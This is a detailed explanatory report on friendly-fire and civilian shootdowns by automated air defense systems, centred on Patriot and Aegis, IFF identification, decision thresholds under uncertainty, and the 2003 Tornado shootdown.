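# Fratricide and misidentification by automated air defense systems

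## How an automated air defense system decides to fire

An automated air defense system uses radar, computers and guided missiles to protect a ship, base or city from air attack. The radar detects airborne objects, the computers estimate what each one is and how threatening it is, and the system then either recommends a launch to its crew or launches a missile itself. Militaries automated this work because modern aircraft and missiles approach too quickly, and sometimes too many at once, for people to do it all by hand. But wartime airspace usually also contains friendly aircraft, and often airliners, and the short time available makes it hard to notice that the system or its crew has picked the wrong target.

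Fratricide, or friendly fire, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Shooting down civilians by mistake is a separate category because the victims belong to no force, though the errors that cause it can be much the same. Neither category includes deliberate attacks, in which the crew knows what the target is and means to hit it. Both kinds of accident usually result from misidentification, which is any error about what an object is, or whose it is, that makes a friendly or civilian aircraft appear to be a valid target.

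US forces have mistakenly shot down both civilian and friendly aircraft. On 3 July 1988, the Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22–23 March, killing its crew of two, and a Navy F/A-18C on 2 April, killing the pilot. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, lists both Patriot shootdowns and dates the first 23 March.

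### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is the US Army's truck-mounted air and missile defense system, in service since 1984. Its basic fighting unit, the battery, has one radar, eight launchers, a power plant, a set of antenna masts and a truck-mounted shelter called the engagement control station. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) says the shelter is the only part of the battery with people in it during an engagement. Two operators sit there at display consoles, next to the weapons control computer. According to Bertuccelli, the tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, while the tactical control assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. AFCENT, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East, counts a crew of three in the shelter.

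The launchers stand apart from the shelter and receive commands by fiber-optic cable or radio. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army manual, lists each launcher's capacity as four PAC-2 missiles, which explode close to the target, or 16 PAC-3 missiles, which destroy it by hitting it.

A battalion of several batteries runs its air battle from a nearly identical shelter called the information and coordination central, or coordination center for short. A tactical director and an assistant sit at its two consoles. Its computer merges what the batteries, neighboring units and higher headquarters have detected, resolves conflicts when two sources identify the same object differently, and works out which battery should engage which target. The U.S. Army's 1997 description excludes tactical ballistic missiles from this last task, which seems to leave much of the ballistic missile fight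 to the batteries' own computers.

Aegis, the Navy's counterpart, is a shipboard system that combines long-range radar, computers, large displays and missiles. The crew runs it from the combat information center, where petty officers at consoles track and identify contacts and report them over internal voice circuits to the officers who direct the ship's weapons. The reporting chain between the petty officers and the captain includes a tactical action officer and one or more anti-air warfare officers. On the Vincennes, the captain relied on one officer, seated beside him, to sort through the air reports and recommend what to do.

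The captain ordered the launch and turned the firing key himself. He had first told the task force commander, aboard another ship, that he meant to fire, and the commander agreed on condition that he warn the aircraft. The rules in force also let a commander on the scene declare a contact hostile without consulting anyone if there was no time to ask. The computer played a smaller part in these judgments than the word "automated" might suggest, because people had to identify the type of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do this.

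### From radar return to intercept

The services use slightly different names for the steps of an engagement but follow them in much the same order. Patriot is the clearer example because its computer handles more of the steps.

A Patriot engagement begins with detection. The radar searches the sector it faces without an operator at the antenna. When the crew sets up the battery beforehand, it enters the site's location, maps the terrain that blocks the radar's view, and loads surveillance areas, priorities, launch zones and the doctrine that the computer will apply to engagements. Some of the human judgment in an engagement therefore happens before any aircraft appears.

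The computer uses the radar's returns to build a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and height under an assigned number. An operator can select a track on the screen, call up its data, view the path the object has flown, or drop the track.

The computer then classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, an anti-radiation missile (one that homes on radar emissions) or another type of object. Identification determines whether it is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The U.S. Army's (2020) manual on air and missile defense operations treats classification as part of identification, but it helps to separate them because one can fail without the other. Even when a crew knows that friendly jets are nearby, one can be shot down if the computer has labeled it a missile.

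To identify an object, the computer can send a coded radio query, known as IFF, that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. It also weighs passive evidence. Operators can contribute more at this step by triggering another query, assigning an identity themselves, or asking other units what they see. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that the human role in these early steps is to bring in outside information and context. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's study of the 2003 losses.

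The computer then estimates what each hostile track is heading for and when it will arrive, and ranks the tracks in the order the battery should engage them. It pairs each target with a launcher and works out the missile's first turn after launch. The operators see the ranking and can choose to fire one missile and then check the result, fire two with a set delay between them, or fire two as close together as possible.

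Up to this point the computer does the same work in both of Patriot's engagement modes. The modes part at the launch.

| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Recommends an engagement and waits | Launches at the targets it has ranked |
| Operator | Presses the engage button to fire | Watches, and can override |
| If the operator does nothing | No missile leaves | A missile leaves |

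The choice of mode also affects how operators treat the earlier steps, even though the software is the same. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator presses the button, so the operator has a reason to check the target's classification and identity first. In automatic mode, the check is optional, and an operator who makes it has to finish before the system fires.

Three overrides apply to individual targets. "Engage hold" blocks an automatic launch against a track. "Cease fire" stops further launches but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" also sends a destruct command to any missile on its way to the target. The battery can do this because it stays in contact with its missile after launch. In the final phase of flight, the older missiles pick up radar energy reflected off the target and relay what they receive to the ground, where the computer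 calculates steering commands and sends them back.

So a Patriot crew can, in principle, change its mind after firing. How useful this is depends on the missile's flight time. The Vincennes's missiles, from a different system, hit the airliner 21 seconds after they left the ship. With a similar flight time, an operator would have about 21 seconds to receive new information, believe it and find the right button.

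According to Hawley, one of the contractor's engineers said they had adapted the control logic for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies there, and in a nuclear war a commander might accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. When the Army first fielded it, the guidance was not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using that mode in earnest in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles.

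### How much time a person has

That change was made because crews have so little time. Bertuccelli gives total flight times of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein ballistic missile and three to four minutes for its Al Samoud. The crew gets only a fraction of this. The presentation allows about 20 seconds for radars and other sensors to detect the launch and pass on the warning, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify the track and its likely point of impact, and 20 more to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor, which then needs time to reach its target. These numbers are rough, but Hawley, who has far longer experience of the system, also concludes that the process is "too complex and time-limited for direct, in-the-loop human participation." If several missiles arrive together, the crew has even less time for each.

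A crew usually has minutes to decide whether to fire on an approaching aircraft, but the person with the authority to fire can have much less. The Vincennes's radar picked up Flight 655 at 47 nautical miles, closing at five or six miles a minute, and the captain had to act before it came much nearer than ten. That left six or seven minutes, and the U.S. Department of Defense put the actual interval from detection to the decision to fire at seven minutes and five seconds. The captain learned of the contact only about four minutes before he decided, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, judged that he really had less than one minute to make the decision.

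Ballistic missiles are also easier to recognize because they follow a trajectory that no airliner or fighter flies. The U.S. Army's 2020 manual recommends basing the rules for engaging them on that trajectory. The case for automatic fire is therefore strongest against ballistic missiles, where the crew has the least time and normally the least doubt, but it depends on correct classification. If the computer labels a friendly jet as an incoming missile, as it did with the Tornado in 2003, the crew must respond as quickly as it would to a missile and loses the minutes it would have had to assess an aircraft.

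### Permission to fire, and supervision

In either mode, a battery's permission to fire depends on the rules of engagement, which are orders specifying when, and on whose authority, a crew may shoot. The joint force commander approves these rules, and an area air defense commander, usually the officer in charge of the force's air component, controls the firing. Army officers still command the batteries, so the officer responsible for a Patriot crew often cannot authorize its shots.

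The rules include a weapons control status. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defense or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, it may fire at targets that meet the criteria for hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly, including unknown aircraft. Patriot's console has a button for each status, so an order from headquarters also becomes a setting in the battery's computer.

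The rules also set how much permission a unit needs to fire. Under centralized control, a higher headquarters authorizes each engagement. Under decentralized control, it monitors engagements and intervenes only when necessary. The U.S. Army uses "autonomous operations" to mean that a unit has lost all contact with its headquarters and its own commander must decide. The term is unrelated to automatic mode, since a battery can run in automatic or semi-automatic mode with or without that contact.

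Under all of these rules, every commander keeps the right to protect the unit from attack. The Persian Gulf rules of 1988 required positive identification before a ship engaged an aircraft, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Such an exception can matter a great deal in practice, because a crew under threat has to judge intent from course, speed, altitude and radio silence.

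The operator of a highly automated system monitors the process and intervenes when it errs, but does not perform each step. Engineers call this supervisory control. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) sets out a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, which is close to Patriot's semi-automatic mode. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the action before it acts, which is roughly Patriot's automatic mode.

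The two levels are adjacent on the scale, but Hawley and colleagues describe the switch between them as trading control to the computer rather than sharing it. Hawley later criticized Patriot for making this trade nearly all-or-nothing. In automatic mode, operators have few chances to influence how the computer conducts an engagement, so a supervisor with doubts can do little more than block targets one at a time or take back full control.

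## Telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones

An operator who doubts the computer's judgment of a track needs other evidence, such as the aircraft's IFF reply, the way it flies, its position relative to agreed routes, the fine detail of its radar echo, data from other units' sensors, or a radio call to the pilot. The Defense Science Board (1996), a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, described identification as combining several such sources, each right only some of the time, into one statistical judgment. The rules of engagement set how strong that judgment must be before anyone may fire.

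### IFF, and why silence proves little

Identification friend or foe (IFF) dates from the Second World War, when radar began to show aircraft too far away to recognize by eye. In the system the US and its allies use now, an interrogator sends a query on 1030 megahertz and the aircraft's transponder replies on 1090. Civil air traffic control uses the same two frequencies, so airliners and fighters answer some of the same queries. Each format of query and reply is called a mode.

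| Mode | Main use | Encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ships track aircraft and other ships | No |
| 2 | Military identification, for example when a carrier guides aircraft in through bad weather | No |
| 3 | Air traffic control, civil and military; an added mode, C, gives altitude | No |
| 4 | Military friend-or-foe check | Yes |
| 5 | Replacement for Mode 4 | Yes |

Pilots set the unencrypted codes by hand, so a friend can set the wrong one and an enemy can imitate one. In the electronic warfare handbook that the engineering website RF Cafe reprints, Mode 4 is the only one of the first four modes that truly separates friend from foe. Its query is encrypted, and a transponder needs the right key to answer. A valid reply is therefore strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, provided that the crew attaches it to the right track. (The Vincennes's crew linked a Mode 2 signal, which suggested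 a military aircraft, to the airliner.)

Silence is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because many aircraft that pose no threat will not answer. Airliners and neutral aircraft carry no military keys. A friendly aircraft may have the wrong key or a broken transponder, as the Tornado seems to have had in 2003. Pilots sometimes switch the transponder off, since an enemy who can trigger it can use the replies to find them. Even when the interrogator and transponder both work, the reply may not get through. Mode 4 uses a simple signal that is vulnerable to interference and echoes off the ground.

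The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, concluded that systems that query aircraft and wait for a reply can sort them only into friends and unknowns. The study added that most shooters would hesitate to fire on an aircraft just because it had not replied. Another method is needed to identify the enemies among the unknowns.

### Evidence from the radar and the flight plan

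A track's speed, height and direction give some indication of what it is. This works well for ballistic missiles, but less well when a friendly aircraft's flight matches the computer's template for a threat, even briefly. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that in Iraq, Patriot misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Operational tests had already revealed classification errors.

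These errors were especially dangerous because Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in the war, according to a review of its performance by the Defense Science Board (2005). Its task was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. A friendly jet that the computer correctly labeled as an aircraft should therefore have been fairly safe, whether or not it answered IFF, but a jet mislabeled as a missile lost that protection.

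Radar can sometimes identify the type of aircraft. The spinning parts of a jet engine alter the frequencies in the echo, and a computer can compare the pattern with a library of known types. Other techniques measure the target's shape along the radar beam or build a rough image of it. Because the target does not need to cooperate, these methods can supply positive evidence that it is hostile. But many of them work only under limited conditions, and they are expensive to add to an existing radar. They also identify the model rather than the owner, so they help little when both sides fly F-16s or Mirages. Crews can also listen for the target's own radar, and advanced receivers may recognize an individual transmitter, but only if the target is transmitting.

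Planners can also reserve routes, heights and times for friendly aircraft. This needs no special equipment on the aircraft, and the Defense Science Board recommended "safe return corridors" in 2005 as extra protection alongside IFF. The method fails if a pilot strays or has to take a shortcut home, or if the battery has an old version of the plan, and an enemy who learns the route can use it. For friendly fire of all kinds, the Office of Technology Assessment blamed bad navigation, communication, planning and discipline, along with faulty equipment, at least as often as misidentification.

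Keeping friendly aircraft and missile batteries apart also has a military drawback, because neither can then defend the other's airspace. *Who Goes There* identified the joint use of fighters and surface-to-air missiles as a case where the danger of fratricide was the main limit on tactics. In the early 1990s the US military tested whether the two could share a zone, and simulated fratricide exceeded 30% in some trials. The Defense Science Board did not take that figure literally and attributed it to a complex procedure that nobody had practiced enough. Still, the result suggests that much of the safety in ordinary operations comes from separation.

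### Help from outside the battery

Another unit may have identifying information that the battery lacks. For example, an airborne radar aircraft might have tracked a plane from its takeoff at a friendly airfield. A data link has to carry that information to the battery, and the computers have to match the two units' tracks of the same plane. If they fail to match them, one plane can appear as two, with only one labeled friendly. If they match the wrong tracks, the label can be assigned to a different aircraft.

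In 2003 much of this sharing did not happen. The Defense Science Board concluded that people tended to assume Patriot, Aegis and airborne radars routinely exchanged and matched their data, but that the links and the means of matching tracks were "simply not there". A battery could be "very much alone", and even its closest connection, to its battalion headquarters, was weak in some cases.

A radio call, seemingly the most direct way to identify an aircraft, works only if the pilot is listening on the right frequency, realizes the call is for that aircraft, and answers in time. The caller often knows only the aircraft's position, course and speed, which may fit more than one aircraft in a busy area. If the computer has labeled a jet as a missile, the air defense crew has no obvious reason to call, because a missile has no pilot to answer.

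In 1996, the Defense Science Board supported a trial of an automated alternative to voice radio. A shooter would use a military data network to broadcast the position it was about to fire at, and any friendly aircraft there would reply "don't shoot me" within a few seconds. This would avoid the problems of voice radio, but it would protect only aircraft that were on the network and whose replies arrived before the launch.

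Because every source of identification has gaps, commanders can require several to agree. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition fighters could fire only if the target gave no friendly IFF reply, a positive sign showed it was hostile, and an outside source such as an airborne radar aircraft confirmed this. No coalition aircraft was lost to friendly fire in that war. The rule probably explains only part of that result, because Iraq posed so little threat from the air that ground and ship batteries could hold their fire against aircraft. The rule also kept some aircraft out of the fight. Navy F/A-18s lacked the equipment to meet it, and the services later planned to fit 450 of them with interrogators for more than $200 million.

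### Mode 4's record and the move to Mode 5

Doubts about Mode 4 arose years before the Iraq war. In 1996 the Defense Science Board heard conflicting accounts of how well the equipment worked in the field. It still considered the system reliable in most situations, and advised the services to defer major upgrades and make sure their existing equipment worked. In November 2001 a council of senior officers ordered the services to strengthen their Mode 4 procedures. The resulting manual, the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), gained approval about three months before the invasion.

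A Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq. The task force was not surprised, because many training exercises had shown the same weakness, but it was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. The full report is classified, and the public summary gives no failure rate for Mode 4. The task force also warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what caused a shootdown.

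Mode 5, the replacement, has new encryption and a new signal. Armada International, a defense magazine, reported that Mode 5 changes its code every few seconds to make eavesdropping harder. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal 2014 report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, described two further changes. Transponders wait for a random interval before replying, so that replies from closely spaced aircraft don't overlap. They also answer a "lethal interrogation", a final query just before launch, even when they are on standby. This should protect a pilot who has deliberately switched to standby, but not an airliner or a pilot whose transponder is broken.

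The move to Mode 5 has been slow. DOT&E reported in 2012 that the Navy had approved full-rate production that July. In June 2013, US and allied aircraft flew 272 sorties off the US East Coast to test whether equipment from different manufacturers worked together. Much of it did, including sets on F-15s and F-16s, but the testers found deficiencies in Patriot and Aegis, the systems most relevant here. Neither could make full use of the lethal interrogation. The Aegis interrogator would not start at first because the published instructions were wrong. Some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identities directly over Link 16, a military data link, because the services had not all adopted the same version of the message standard. The services planned to declare full capability in fiscal 2020.

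Allies have also been converting to Mode 5. Britain awarded a £260 million contract to fit it to about 350 units, from aircraft and destroyers to army missile launchers, according to Airforce Technology's *Identification Friend or Foe*. BAE Systems announced that its latest combined interrogator and transponder for the F-16 had passed certification to the US and NATO standard, according to D'Urso's *BAE Systems’ New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration* (October 2026). The certification covers the equipment alone, and the Air Force still has to test it on the aircraft.

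Newer equipment has not ended mistaken shootdowns. Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es in March 2026, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). New Lines Magazine asked whether the jets' transponders had failed to reply or the shooter's side had failed to recognize the reply, the same two possibilities that come up after most IFF failures.

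### Rare errors in a crowded sky

Better identification lowers the error rate, but the number of friendly aircraft in the sky matters just as much. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by individual aircraft) and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days of war in Iraq. That is about 4,600 friendly flights for each missile engagement, a ratio the Board gave as 4,000 to one. According to Hawley, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

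The two friendly aircraft shot down amounted to one in every 20,500 sorties (two in 41,000), but 18% of engagements (two in 11), which the Army considered unacceptable. There were so many friendly flights that even a very low error rate per flight produced about as many wrongful shots as correct ones.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the connection explicit. It is simplest with odds:

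odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence are 9 to 41,000, the ratio of missiles to friendly sorties. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence turns up with a hostile object than with a friendly one. Here the evidence is that a battery judged the object to be a target and engaged it. Batteries engaged all nine missiles, a rate of 1, and two of the 41,000 friendly sorties, a rate of 1 in 20,500. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 20,500:

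(9 ÷ 41,000) × 20,500 = 9 ÷ 2

So an object that Patriot engaged was hostile with odds of 9 to 2, or a probability of 82%.

The formula necessarily gives 9 to 2, because the likelihood ratio comes from the same 11 engagements. It is more useful for estimating what would have happened under other conditions. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriot had been equally accurate, the odds would have been 90 to 2, and friends would have made up about 2% of the engagements. With a single missile, the odds would have been 1 to 2, and two of every three engagements would have been fratricides. With nine missiles, Patriot would have needed an error rate ten times lower to reach 2%.

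The same calculation applies to silence on IFF. Suppose 2% of friendly aircraft fail to give a valid reply, an invented figure, and missiles never give one. Silence is then 50 times as common among missiles as among friendly aircraft. Multiplying the odds of 9 to 41,000 by 50 gives roughly 1 to 91, so about 99 in 100 silent objects in that sky would still be friendly. A second source of evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 91 to bring the odds to even. Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the sources fail independently, and an electrical fault that silences a transponder might also cut off the data link.

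The calculation treats each sortie as one chance of error, although several radars might each have observed the same aircraft many times. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If each sortie had produced 50 observations, the error rate would have been about one per million observations. The 11 engagements would still divide nine to two, but an engineer trying to prevent such errors would have to improve on a rate much lower than one in 20,500.

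The risk also varied between flights. Some sorties presumably never came near a Patriot battery, while a jet with a dead transponder descending toward one was in far more danger than average. And two wrongful shots are too few to estimate the rate precisely. By the usual statistical test, they are compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per 41,000 sorties.

### When the evidence is good enough to fire

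Odds of 9 to 2 do not by themselves tell a crew whether to fire. That depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, W the cost of a wrongful shot, and L the cost of letting an attacker through. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × L. Firing is the better choice when the second is larger, which rearranges to:

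p ÷ (1 − p) > W ÷ L

The crew should fire when the odds that the track is hostile exceed the harm from a wrongful shot divided by the harm from letting an attacker through. The rule leaves out the price of interceptors and the chance that they miss.

The following example uses invented numbers and counts only deaths. Suppose that a wrongful shot kills an aircrew of two, and that a missile with a conventional warhead kills one person on average if it gets through, since many would land harmlessly. The threshold for firing is then odds of 2 to 1 that the track is hostile, so odds of 9 to 2 justify firing. If the missile may carry a chemical warhead and would kill 40 people on average, the threshold falls to 1 to 20, and the air defense crew should fire at a track with only a 5% chance of being hostile. If the possible victim is an airliner with 290 people aboard and the attacker would kill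 one, the threshold rises to 290 to 1, far above 9 to 2.

A sky full of friends leaves this threshold where it was, but it raises the amount of evidence needed to reach it, because the odds start so much lower. The likelihood ratio needed is the threshold divided by the starting odds:

| Situation | Starting odds (hostile to friendly) | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq in 2003, conventional warhead | 9 to 41,000 | 2 to 1 | About 9,100 |
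| Iraq in 2003, chemical warhead | 9 to 41,000 | 1 to 20 | About 230 |
| Heavy raid with as many missiles as friends, conventional warhead | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 |
| The same raid, chemical warhead | 1 to 1 | 1 to 20 | 0.05 |

In the last case, the crew should fire unless the evidence favors a friend by at least 20 to 1. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition commanders in 2003 wanted to intercept missiles at high altitude because they worried about chemical warheads. Intercepting a missile higher requires launching earlier, so the fear of chemical weapons both lowers the threshold for firing and leaves less time to gather evidence.

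The rule also assumes that the crew must decide immediately. If the crew can wait and still have time to shoot, waiting is often better because more evidence may arrive. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses has argued for such "tactical patience" when the attacker threatens only a machine. L is small when nobody is at risk, so the threshold is high. The argument applies only partly to a Patriot battery, which has soldiers in its shelter.

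Commanders in effect choose a threshold for a whole force when they write the rules of engagement; nobody works out the odds at a console. The Office of Technology Assessment and the Defense Science Board both drew the trade-off as a pair of curves. As the rules become stricter, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, and the total is lowest somewhere in between. The rules that minimize fratricide therefore usually do not minimize total casualties. Commanders never see these curves in practice and have to judge where they are on them. The curves also show that better identification can reduce losses to the enemy as well as to friendly fire, because it lets commanders loosen the rules.

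The best point also moves as the fighting changes. In 2003 Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. The Board's 2005 task force considered this approach suitable for heavy missile attacks, but the crews used it in a sky with thousands of friendly flights for every missile.

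## Configuring the system before the fight: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

By the time an operator sees a suspicious track, other people have made most of the decisions that determine whether the battery will fire, and an operator with a minute or less to act can change almost none of them. Software engineers have chosen which flight characteristics identify a track as a missile. Commanders have written the rules of engagement, picked the operating mode, and decided whether the computer or the operator assigns identities. Someone has delivered, or failed to deliver, the radios and current IFF codes to the site.

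The Patriot batteries were in different modes in the two shootdowns of 2003. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre's report for the think tank CNAS, says the battery that destroyed the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode and fired on a person's command. The batteries involved in the loss of the F/A-18 ten days later were in automatic mode, and the officer whose order set off the launch probably did not mean to fire. Switching off automatic mode would therefore have prevented at most one of the losses.

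### A control mode from nuclear missile defense

The logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a nuclear missile defense system that was nearly autonomous. According to Hawley, a commander gave permission to begin, and the computer then controlled most of the battle. The United States deployed Safeguard only briefly before giving it up as part of a treaty with the Soviet Union.

This made sense for Safeguard. Its targets were very probably warheads, and letting a nuclear warhead through would have done far more harm than a mistaken launch, so even low odds that a target was hostile would have justified firing. Patriot operated around friendly aircraft and had mostly conventional weapons to stop, so its targets were less likely to be hostile and firing required more certainty.

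Hawley calls the borrowed logic "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Around 1980 some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the preferred way to run Patriot, but Hawley's early studies suggested it was unsuitable against aircraft. The Army at first told crews to avoid the mode but kept it in the system, because Safeguard had made it available and some Cold War scenarios might have called for it.

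Upgrades from 1988 onward gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which made its task more like Safeguard's. Crews used automatic fire against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft after classification errors. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper on the known problems of automation in air defense. He urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious with the automatic mode, but he did not persuade them.

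### Why commanders wanted automatic fire

The main argument for automatic fire against a salvo of ballistic missiles is that a crew may not have time to engage them all manually. By Bertuccelli's rough figures, a crew facing Al Samoud missiles could have as little as 160 seconds after the warning, and needs 30 to 80 seconds to verify each track and prepare an interceptor. A crew handling one track at a time could therefore engage two (160 ÷ 80) to five (160 ÷ 30) missiles in that time, before allowing for the interceptors' flight. If eight missiles arrived together, at least three would not be fired on. A computer can process the tracks in parallel instead of one at a time.

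Because the computer predicts where each missile will land, a battery can also save its interceptors for the dangerous ones. Patriot units in Iraq engaged nine missiles and left six alone because of where they were predicted to land, according to Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

Hawley criticizes how the Army used automatic mode but accepts this argument for it. Operators who trust the computer too little and keep intervening during a mass attack could let missiles through.

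Commanders had reason to expect a heavy attack in 2003. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, described intelligence briefings that predicted a preemptive missile strike with chemical, biological or other such warheads. That strike never came, and over 30 days, with friendly aircraft present throughout, Patriot units had 15 missiles to consider. That was an average of one every two days, though some may have arrived together.

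Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, wanted much tighter rules for firing. He pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the coalition controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft in it had to be American or British. But Patriot already had no assigned role against aircraft, and both crews thought they were firing at missiles. Tighter rules would have helped only if they had also applied to missile tracks, and every extra check on those tracks takes time that a crew needs to stop a real missile.

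### The Tornado: a descent that matched a missile's

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, still 22 March in London, the pilot had just begun to descend and was slightly below 18,000 feet. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried it by IFF, got no reply and fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

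The computer used the missile symbol because the Tornado met the criteria for a missile. Patriot recognizes hostile missiles partly by their flight profile, including speed, altitude and angle of descent, and partly by the lack of an IFF reply. The engineers had written the criteria for anti-radiation missiles to cover the many types available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad. The RAF board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

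Broad criteria are a reasonable default for an army that doesn't know where it will fight next, because they catch unfamiliar missiles. But they also misidentify some descending jets as missiles. In Iraq, the broad criteria brought very little benefit, since the only target that any US Patriot unit engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

The Army had known about the risk from operational tests. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, nobody had corrected the fault, and operators did not learn about it in training.

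A valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the missile label and the launch. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before engine start and found that it worked. A British missile unit that regularly queried departing aircraft logged no fault, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. But the RAF board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The crew had no reason to use the procedures for flying home without IFF.

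The battery could not use Mode 1 either. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used this unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the current values. The board counted this as a contributing factor, though it may have made no difference. Mode 1 would have helped only if the fault was limited to the encrypted part of the transponder, because a transponder that had lost all power could not have replied in any mode.

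The battery probably lacked the codes because it was poorly connected. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The board described the battery as operating autonomously despite this link. Full voice and data links would have given the crew a wider picture of the air traffic, and the board thought this would have made them more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. FlightGlobal described the operators as newly trained. The board considered them fully trained but said their training had focused on generic threats and paid too little attention to Iraq's own weapons and to false alarms.

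The route home added to the danger. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights, but the procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were or how far their missiles could reach. Responsibility was split between the land commander in Kuwait, who held operational command of the Army's air defense units, and an air operations center in Saudi Arabia, which coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defense. Liaison staff linked the two headquarters, but the board found a breakdown in planning and communication.

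The crew followed its rules, which allowed the battery to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defense, and the track met every condition. The board criticized the rules themselves because they let a mislabeled friendly aircraft become a permitted target. US Central Command's explanation was narrower. Its investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board's account is more useful because transponders will sometimes fail, and narrower criteria, better communications or a different route might each have saved an aircraft without a working one.

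The computer's identification, IFF and the human operator all failed when the Tornado was shot down. These failures were partly linked, although CNAS describes the three systems as independent. The computer treated the jet as a missile partly because it received no IFF reply, so a single electrical fault probably contributed to two of the three failures. The operator then had to judge the track mainly from the computer's symbol and the same missing reply. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the crew queried the Tornado again before firing, but a second query adds almost no information when the transponder isn't working.

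### How long the crew had

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley, in the 2007 review for the Army Research Laboratory, says they had less than ten seconds. The Cove puts the whole sequence, from when the jet was labelled a missile to when it was destroyed, at three minutes.

These figures may measure different intervals. The three minutes include the interceptor's flight and could easily include a one-minute decision. Hawley's figure comes from a passage about the speed needed against ballistic missiles and may cover only the final choice to fire. This is a guess, because neither Hawley nor the Ministry of Defence specifies when its interval began. The RAF board's estimate is probably the better measure of the crew's total time, since the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

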